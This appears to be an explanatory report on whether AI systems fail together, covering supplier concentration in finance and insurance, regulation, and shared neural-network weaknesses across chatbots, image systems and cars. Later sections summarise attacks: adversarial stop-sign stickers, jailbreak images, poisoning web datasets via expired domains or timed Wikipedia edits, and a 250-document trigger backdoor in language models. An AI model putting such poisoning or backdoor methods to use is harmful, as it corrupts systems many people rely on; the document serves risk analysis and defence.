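People who hold the third view think one fault could stop both a bank's chatbot and a driverless car if they depend on the same model or the same cloud servers. They think knowing that both run on neural networks tells us little about whether they will fail together. Airlines treat jet engines in much the same way. Nearly every airliner has them, but when one manufacturer finds a cracked fan blade, airlines ground only the aircraft with that manufacturer's engine.

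Financial authorities and insurers are the main supporters of this view, and they worried about shared suppliers long before they worried about AI. But some of them have recently begun to warn about similar models from different suppliers too, which is harder to reconcile with the view.

### Why insurers count suppliers

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an outage that costs $1 million, so it pays out $10 million in an average year. If 300 of the firms use the same cloud supplier, one long outage there could cost the insurer $300 million.

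Insurers call this *accumulation risk*. According to cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*, the reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that three companies controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. Shared models can create the same problem. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a warning from Gallagher Re, another reinsurance firm, that flaws in widely used foundation models could cause losses in many industries and countries at once.

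Dependence on a chip supplier is different, because chips keep running after their manufacturer stops delivering new ones. Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken* cites a finding by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics that 88% of Taiwan's semiconductor plants are in areas of extreme earthquake risk. An earthquake there could delay new data centres for months or years, but it wouldn't shut down existing chatbots.

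### The warnings from financial authorities

In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, named dependence on outside suppliers and the concentration of those suppliers as key weaknesses. The Financial Stability Board (2025) then examined the AI supply chain for criticality (how much harm a supplier's failure would do), concentration (how few suppliers there are) and substitutability (how easily a bank could switch to another). It also acknowledged that supplier dependence and market correlations are particularly hard to monitor, partly because authorities have little data.

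The Financial Stability Board's newest statement is an August 2026 letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the board's summary (Financial Stability Board, 2026), the letter focuses on how the most advanced AI models affect cyber risk and calls for resilience among critical suppliers. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so agreement between the two institutions is not independent confirmation.

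In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that AI was contributing to "deeper interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers". The report also mentions recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also considered what might happen if agents at different institutions reacted to similar information.

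Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had raised this possibility in June. The Next Web (2026) quotes her warning that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress". Her scenario doesn't require a common supplier, so it goes beyond a strict version of the third view. It is close to the argument Gensler and Lily Bailey made in 2020.

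### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey UK financial firms about their use of AI. Their third survey covered 118 firms (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*), and 75% of them used AI (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024). The three largest suppliers in each category had combined shares of 73% for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data (CMS, *BoE/FCA*).

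A fourth survey followed in October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) summarises its results.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI from outside suppliers | A third of use cases | 39% of AI systems |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% | 79%, including other computing services |
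| Share of the three largest model suppliers | 44% | 54%, for models accessed over the internet |

Concentration appears to have risen, but the two surveys aren't fully comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings are based on 105 full responses.

The 2026 shares count relationships between firms and suppliers, so they can understate how many firms use the same supplier. Suppose 100 firms each use two model suppliers, making 200 relationships. If the largest supplier accounts for 18% of those relationships, it serves 36% of the firms. The count also gives a chatbot for writing emails the same weight as a model that detects fraud.

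Whether a second supplier makes a firm safer depends on whether the firm can use either supplier or needs both. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other. A firm that can use either one has no service 0.01% of the time. If the firm's system needs both, at least one is unavailable 1.99% of the time, which is worse than the 1% it would face with a single supplier. In a survey, firms said that many of their cloud suppliers were both highly critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving.

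Firms also know less about the models they buy than about those they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, against 24% for systems from outside. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the views of industry and public-sector experts, which the Bank stresses are not its own. According to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members worried about suppliers changing their models at short notice. One change could alter the behaviour of hundreds of firms' systems on the same day, even if none of those firms had changed its own software.

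A supplier may also stop a service on purpose. The trade association UK Finance notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, just as a break-in could. This is a serious problem for the idea of repairing a shared model once for everybody, because even a justified shutdown of a dangerous model could leave every customer without one.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, covered the same danger under the heading of market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that a flaw in a widely used general-purpose system could disrupt many organisations at once. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, and its two chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy.

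### Simulated investors

The European Central Bank has published an experiment on whether the type of AI matters when no supplier is at fault. As the ECB describes it, Anand and colleagues had several independent AI agents act as investors in a mutual fund, each deciding whether to withdraw its money.

Such a fund is dangerous because investors who leave early impose costs on those who stay. Suppose 100 investors have €1 each in a fund. Anyone who leaves gets the €1 back, but the fund has to sell assets worth €1.25 to raise it quickly. The remaining assets then grow by 10%.

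- 10 investors leave: (100 − 12.5) × 1.1 / 90 = €1.07 for each investor who stays
- 40 investors leave: (100 − 50) × 1.1 / 60 = €0.92 for each investor who stays

Staying is better only if no more than 26 investors leave. An investor who expects more than 26 to leave should therefore leave too, even if the fund's assets are sound.

Some of the agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates what each action pays and adjusts the estimate after every round. Suppose an agent expects €1.05 from staying but receives €0.92 when it stays. If it moves its estimate halfway towards the result, the new estimate is €0.985, which is less than the certain €1 from leaving. It therefore leaves next time, which reduces the payoff for everyone who stays.

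In the experiment, the Q-learning agents coordinated well but were prone to runs like those on a bank. Agents based on large language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. The ECB working paper concludes that "AI architecture is itself a source of financial instability", using "architecture" broadly to mean the type of AI.

This result counts against the view that only suppliers matter, because agents that learned separately still ran on the fund together. However, the game connects the agents through their payoffs, much as prices connect trading firms, and human investors run on funds too. The experiment also doesn't test deep learning as a common method, because basic Q-learning uses a table of estimates and needs no neural network. It does support the claim that we can predict little about how two systems will behave under stress from the fact that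 both are called "AI".

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act comes close to the third view by attaching systemic risk to individual models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". An outage at a cloud supplier doesn't count, even if it stops many services, because it isn't specific to those capabilities.

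The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens:

- GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens: about 3 × 10²³, or a thirtieth of the threshold
- The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters and at most about 130 billion tokens: less than 3 × 10²⁰, or under a thirty-thousandth of the threshold

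Computation is a poor measure of dependence, since many models have been adapted from BERT, which is far below the threshold. The Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold, and the criteria include whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of designated models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

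Cars come under different rules. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and for fully automated vehicles it also examines how the manufacturer manages safety. The AI Act leaves cars to this system, though the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A recall of driverless cars may involve only a software update.

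Recalls can deal with a defective part that many manufacturers share. US carmakers and importers had to replace about 67 million airbags from a single supplier, Takata. A flaw in a vision-language model that several carmakers fine-tune could cause a similar problem, but investigators would find it harder to trace. An airbag has a part number, but a carmaker might not know which model its supplier started from.

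Financial regulators have powers over suppliers as well as banks. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 critical technology suppliers for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The UK created similar powers but had not used them by April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, could not understand the delay, and that a minister expected the first designations that year.

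No authority in the EU, the UK or the United States seems to have the job of looking for weaknesses common to neural networks in general. The closest equivalent is the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Once they apply, developers will have to protect their systems against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model, both of which are problems of the method. But each developer will have to do this only for its own product, and nobody will have to check whether the same input would fool a competitor's. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of attacks on machine learning but can't force anyone to act on it.

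Incident reports could fill part of this gap, at least within finance. According to Legal 500, the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If several banks reported the same odd mistake, the FCA might notice that their models had something in common.

### What supplier counts miss

Researchers at the University of St. Gallen, working for Zurich Insurance, published the main objection in November 2026. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), they distinguish *concentration*, in which many firms depend on the same supplier, from *correlation*, in which separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, architectures or ways of making decisions. They conclude that spreading work across several suppliers can give firms a false sense of security, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich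 warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*.

The St. Gallen researchers expect correlated failures to show up gradually, as similar complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits against seemingly unrelated firms, and not necessarily as one dramatic outage. Their evidence is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The interviews can show what insurers fear, but can't establish how similar the systems are.

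A second supplier protects against an outage much better than against mistakes. Suppose a bank checks one model with another, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. If p is this error rate and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, the probability that both are wrong is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models from different suppliers are each wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of cases. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, both are wrong on 2.6% of cases, and the second model misses just over half of the first one's mistakes, even though there are still two suppliers.

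Counting suppliers can also miss shared weights. The released version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo builds on a model from Alibaba, so a carmaker that uses Alpamayo and a shop whose chatbot runs on Alibaba's model would appear to have different suppliers. Tracing each model's origins as well as its seller would address this, and the Artificial Intelligence Consortium is already looking for ways to make the supply chain more transparent.

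Supporters of the third view can accept that supplier counts are incomplete and keep their main claim. If two models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data or started from the same weights, the common method still isn't the cause. Supporters can also reply that a supplier's failure affects all its customers at once, whereas similar models need a common trigger to fail together. A regulator can identify a bank's suppliers by asking the bank, but finding similar errors requires running the models on the same cases.

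This reply is convincing for outages, faulty updates and withdrawn services. It would be much weaker if models trained separately on different data made many of the same mistakes, because the method would then be one of the few remaining explanations.

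## Do text, image and driving systems have the same weaknesses?

If the shared method is dangerous by itself, systems that have nothing else in common should still go wrong in similar ways. In all three fields, researchers have documented that networks can make errors when someone deliberately makes small changes to an input, learn to rely on misleading cues, do worse in unfamiliar conditions, and be wrong with high confidence. Much of the evidence on images comes from classifiers, which label what a picture shows, because it is easier to prove that a label is wrong than that a generated picture is.

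### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how changes too small to see can have a large effect. It starts with a linear classifier, which chooses a label from a single score, the weighted sum of its input values.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. Suppose every value changes by that amount, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. If the average absolute weight is 0.01:

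change in score = 150,528 × 1/255 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

With the usual formula for turning such a score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, they typically shift the score by only √150,528 × 1/255 × 0.01, or about 0.015. A classifier can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still have this weakness, and tests with random noise won't reveal it.

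Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. In an experiment that made larger changes to handwritten digits, one deep network's error rate rose from about 1% to 89.4%. Other researchers have disputed the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that adversarial changes take. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a rival theory that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but are easy to disturb.

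Deliberately altered inputs can also fool classifiers much simpler than deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the images were altered to mislead it. A company that replaced a deep network with a simpler learned classifier would lose accuracy and might still have the same weakness.

An attacker can add or replace words in a text, but can't change a word by 1/255 as they could a pixel. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, such as one about cats sleeping for most of their lives. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when a problem counted as a failure if any of three such sentences led to a mistake. But even without the added sentences, three attempts at a problem would include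 at least one mistake about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³), if the mistakes were independent. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by only 1.0 to 2.0.

In the best-known driving case, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack that used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. But a classifier only labels a sign, while a car needs a detector that also finds the sign in a street scene. A reply from the same period, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported the result in its title. Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial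 system.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They drove four recent car models from popular brands towards stop signs and speed limit signs carrying adversarial stickers. The stickers came from three published attacks that aim to hide a sign from the car. The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack set-up, three times each.

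In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both with a stop sign and the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for their attacks on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest rate in its original paper, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

Wang and colleagues think one reason may be a design feature they call *spatial memorization*. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it. A sign visible for only one second was still in memory a minute later. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the probability that it hides the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

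The same feature makes it easier to fake a sign, because one false detection is enough. An attack with only a 10% chance at each moment would succeed at least once 65% of the time. The feature can't explain all the results, because the attacks fooled only one car, which had the feature, and not the car without it. The tests took place in good weather, at or slightly above walking pace, on cars with driver assistance rather than driverless taxis. They still give good reason to doubt that an attack will work on a car just because it works on a researcher's model.

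### Shortcut learning

Gradient descent strengthens a network's reliance on any cue that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the task, such as the grass behind cows in ImageNet pictures. Test pictures often come from the same source as the training pictures, so relying on the cue improves the test score too. It causes errors only when the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

Language models can use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a shortcut to an answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?" To study the cause, they fine-tuned the open OLMo 2 models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly when they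 were written in their subject's usual pattern, but only 40% when they were written in another subject's pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced important words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

Larger versions were no less prone to this than smaller ones. However, the training data tied each subject to one pattern much more strictly than ordinary text does. Results were mixed for models without this special training. When the pattern was unfamiliar, OLMo 2's accuracy at judging whether short messages were positive or negative fell from 85% to 48%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell only from 84% to 81%.

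Image networks can rely on shortcuts that are hard to notice. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' X-rays than in others', so a network could improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. Such a network may seem accurate but make more errors when a new hospital uses it.

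A driving system that learns by imitation can learn to repeat its own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. If a recording contains 100 moments of braking and then 100 of accelerating, a system that copies the previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green. It predicts 99.5% of the driver's actions correctly, but on a real road it would never set off.

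Wen and colleagues trained networks to control six simulated robots by imitating experts. The networks repeated their actions more than the experts did, and those that repeated themselves most tended to perform worst. Some robots never started moving. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) cites earlier research that observed a similar "inertia problem" in driving models.

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite a study in which a simple network that relied on the car's own motion outscored much more elaborate driving models. This suggests that a model can score well on the usual tests by continuing the car's existing motion, because in most recordings the car carries on as before. Their own test gives the car several destinations from the same starting point, so its past movement no longer reveals where it should go. Engineers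 can also discourage this shortcut during training. Bansal and colleagues at Waymo hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other information.

Networks tend to learn shortcuts because of the method, but which shortcuts they learn depends on the data. A network trained on street scenes can't learn to recognise a hospital. Two companies' driving models might well learn the same shortcut, though, because human drivers everywhere spend most of their time continuing what they were already doing.

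### Distribution shift and rare events

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. An average score can hide a serious weakness to such a shift. Suppose a test contains 100,000 street scenes, and 100 of them show something rare, such as a person lying in the road. A model that gets 99% of the ordinary scenes right but only 50% of the rare ones still scores about 99% overall.

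- Overall accuracy: (98,901 + 50) / 100,000 = 98.95%
- Overall accuracy if it handled the rare scenes as well as the others: 99.00%

Fixing every mistake on the rare scenes would raise the total accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Raising the accuracy on ordinary scenes from 99% to 99.1% would correct about 100 scenes, twice as many. Training has a similar bias, because the loss is also an average over examples. Engineers can correct for this by collecting more rare scenes or giving them extra weight, but they first have to know which scenes are missing.

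Language models can fail on questions that look familiar but need a different solution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test called MATH-Perturb, for which Huang and colleagues edited maths problems so that the original way of solving them no longer worked. They reported large drops in accuracy, about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini. This suggests that the models had partly memorised methods that suited the original wording. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

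In 2019, Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a test containing photographs of household objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Leading image-recognition systems scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. People rarely photograph a chair that way, so the networks had seen few examples. Later models trained on far more data did better, which suggests that broader data can reduce this weakness without any change of method.

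In driving, new sensors, new weather or a new city can cause a shift from the training data, according to Sathyam and Li. Zhou and colleagues describe a junction where nearly every recorded driver went straight on. A planner trained on these recordings may produce an unreasonable path when it has to turn. A car's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar conditions. Wen and colleagues explain that if a system trained to imitate an expert driver drifts slightly from the expert's path, it reaches situations the expert never recorded, where it is more likely to make another error. A chatbot has a similar problem, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

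### Confident error

In chatbots, confident errors are called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors first to pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear only once roughly indicates how many similar facts are missing from the data.

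They also derived a more general limit by relating two tasks, producing a true statement and telling true statements from false ones:

error rate when answering ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (true statements / false statements) − calibration error

The sorting task uses equal numbers of true and false statements. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so a model that assigns equal probability to all 365 dates can do no better than chance at sorting, an error rate of 0.5. Calibration error is usually small after pretraining, so the model's error rate when answering is at least about 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is what guessing a date at random would produce.

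The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests of language models discourage this. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the main tests to change their scoring for this reason. Their analysis doesn't depend on transformers or next-token prediction, so a different kind of language model that learned from the same text would have the same difficulty.

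Image generators produce impossible details instead of invented facts, and early ones were notorious for drawing hands with six fingers. A likely reason is that the loss averages the error over the whole picture. An extra finger 20 pixels wide and 60 long covers about 0.1% of a picture with a million pixels, and each part of it may look natural. An image generator also can't flag the hand as uncertain. Classifiers do report a confidence level, but it can be badly wrong. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, the deep network's average confidence was 97.6% on the answers it got wrong because of adversarial changes.

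A perception system can report an object that isn't there, or miss or misidentify one that is. A detector usually gives each possible object a score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer objects but report more phantom ones. In 2022 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla after 354 complaints about cars braking for no apparent reason. The complaints alone don't show whether a network detected a phantom object or something else went wrong.

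Investigators know much more about the crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the road. The wrong labels came from perception, but discarding her positions was an ordinary design mistake by the engineers.

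The word "hallucination" makes these errors sound more alike than they are. When a chatbot invents a birthday, the right answer may never have been in its training data, and it could look the date up or decline to answer. Herzberg, by contrast, was in front of the car's sensors the whole time. The car might have spared her if it had handled the sensor readings better or braked for anything solid in its path.

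### What protects a car

A printed sticker can change how a sign looks to a camera, but it doesn't change the distance that lidar measures. Combining the two sensors therefore makes it harder for a trick or a misleading background to cause the system to miss a solid object. How much this helps depends on how independent the two sensors' errors are. For example, a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both sensors, and a single network may process the data from both.

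Lidar helps much less with the meaning of a sign or the colour of a traffic light. A detailed map can supply some of this information, as long as nobody has moved the sign since the company made the map. Repeated observation also helps. A camera that takes ten pictures a second has 30 chances to detect a cyclist in three seconds, though successive pictures are so similar that a network may make the same mistake in all of them.

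A validation layer can reject a dangerous path, but if it relies on the perception system's list of objects and that system has missed a pedestrian, it will approve a path that leads straight to that pedestrian. The layer protects much better if it has its own sensor data and its own way of detecting obstacles.

Driving perception is also easier to test because its task is narrower. A perception system mostly has to recognise what is on and near the road, while a chatbot has to deal with questions on any subject. A car can slow down when its software is uncertain, much as a chatbot can answer "I don't know". But the car may have only a fraction of a second to react, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

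### Do errors carry over from one network to another?

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different parts of the same data, often misread the same adversarial pictures, according to Goodfellow and colleagues.

An experiment with handwritten digits gives some idea of how much the weakness carries over between networks. Researchers made a second network more resistant by including adversarial examples in its training. Adversarial pictures made for this second network gave the original network an error rate of 40.9%, compared with 89.4% for pictures made for the original. Pictures made for the original gave the second network an error rate of 19.6%. Both networks had learned from the same digits, so the shared data could explain the result as well as the shared method. The theory of non-robust features also suggests that the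 data matters, since networks that learn from similar pictures would pick up similar fragile patterns.

Language models also show some transfer. Rajeev and colleagues altered problems until DeepSeek-V3 got them wrong, and succeeded with 574. DeepSeek R1 answered 114 of these incorrectly, or about 20%. When the researchers checked those 114 by hand, they found that only 60% had kept their original meaning, and that R1 was really wrong on about 80% of those. About half of the 114 were therefore real errors, so the true rate of transfer was closer to 10%. The two models are also closely related, because DeepSeek developed R1 from the pretrained version of V3.

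*MSCR* (2025) tested whether wording that causes errors in one company's models also causes them in another's. The researchers replaced single words in maths questions, for example "Josh" with "he", until one of 12 open models gave a wrong answer, then gave the altered questions to two OpenAI models. Accuracy on a set of school-level questions fell by about 16 percentage points for o3 and 17 for GPT-4o, and on harder questions by 7 and 8 points. This is fairly strong evidence that separately developed models can fail on the same wording, although some replacements may have made a question ambiguous, which would mislead any reader.

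The same doubt applies to *Seirênes* (2026), in which researchers trained a model to write misleading hints for a small Qwen model. The hints also reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They typically begin with a sensible first step and then add a false one, so they might well mislead a careful person too, which would make the models' errors weak evidence of a flaw in neural networks.

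Results for vision-language models conflict. In more than 90% of attempts reported in 2025, images made with a method called M-Attack caused commercial models such as GPT-4o to describe a different picture from the one a person would see. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make images that would get models to comply with harmful requests. Their images worked on the models they targeted but hardly ever on others, except nearly identical ones. It may be easier to make a model misdescribe a picture than to override its safety training.

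Wang and colleagues ran the most realistic driving tests, and found that little carried over from research models to commercial cars. But they tested sign detectors, not the vision-language models that companies have begun to use. The finding by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that what such a model is built from matters. An image that misleads Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is probably more likely to mislead NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which builds on it, than to mislead a driving model with an unrelated history. Alpamayo's further training and the rest of the car's software could still keep the error from affecting the driving.

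Chatbots, image systems and cars therefore have the same types of weakness, but this doesn't show that they fail together. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign has no effect on a chatbot. Within one field, the same input sometimes misleads several models, but the rate varies from almost zero to more than 90%, and in most of these experiments the models had related data or weights as well as a common method.

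## Can a defect pass from one system to another through data or weights?

When two models fail on the same input, it is hard to tell whether they learned the fault from the same data, got it from the same starting weights or would have developed it anyway. Researchers get a clearer answer by deliberately putting a defect into a dataset or model and then looking for it in another model, as they have done with poisoned documents and distillation. For the web images used to train image generators, the evidence comes mostly from defects that people found after training.

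### Shared datasets

Developers of language models take much of their training text from the same public websites, and several image generators were trained on the same collections of captioned pictures. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share training data also fail the same people. They trained some groups of models on shared data and others on separate data, then compared the ratio of observed to expected joint failures in each group.

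Suppose three employers' models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.1% of these applicants would be rejected by all three. If 2% actually are, the observed rate is 20 times the expected rate. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data usually raised this ratio.

The ratio can mislead when the models being compared have different error rates. Suppose three models each wrongly reject 30% of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same applicant 2.7% of the time. That share can't exceed 30%, so the ratio can't exceed about 11. With a ratio of 5, all three would wrongly reject 13.5% of applicants, nearly seven times as many as in the first example, although the ratio is much lower.

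The best-known defect in a shared dataset involves LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion web links to pictures with captions, from the German non-profit LAION. According to 404 Media, Stability AI helped pay for the dataset and used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Google trained its Imagen generator partly on an earlier, smaller LAION collection.

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the training dataset LAION-5B contained images of child sexual abuse. Thiel and his colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory used hashing, which turns a picture into a short code that software can compare with the codes of known illegal images. They found more than 3,000 suspected cases and confirmed 1,008 of them. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*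 (2023) notes that they checked only part of the dataset, so the full number is probably higher.

LAION took its datasets offline. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford researchers wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports that LAION put LAION-5B back online the following year with thousands of links removed.

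Cleaning the list doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, and people who had downloaded the old Stable Diffusion could keep using it. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) presents the case as an example of inheritance, because users reportedly got Stable Diffusion to produce similar illegal images. Inheritance is plausible here but hard to prove, because the confirmed images were about one in 5 million and a generator can combine things it learned separately from lawful pictures. To measure how much the illegal images contributed, somebody would have to train the same model without them.

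### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also put a defect into shared data deliberately. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that this was practical with web data. A dataset like LAION-5B contains links to pictures rather than the pictures, so someone who buys an expired domain can put different pictures at the linked addresses before the next developer downloads them. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of an earlier LAION collection for $60.

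Wikipedia has a similar weakness, because it publishes copies of its articles at predictable times. An attacker can change an article just before it is copied, and the copy will keep the change even if volunteers soon correct the article. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models.

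To find out how much poisoned text an attacker needs, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

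The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the training data:

- 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens: 0.0035%
- 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens: 0.00016%

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents for the largest model. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

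The models in the main experiment had different sizes and random starting weights, so the backdoor must have come through the data. If five companies trained on a web crawl that contained the same 250 documents, all five models might respond to the same trigger phrase, and anyone who knew it could use it against all of them. A small number of documents may be easier to slip into a crawl than a large number, but each company filters its data in its own way and might remove them.

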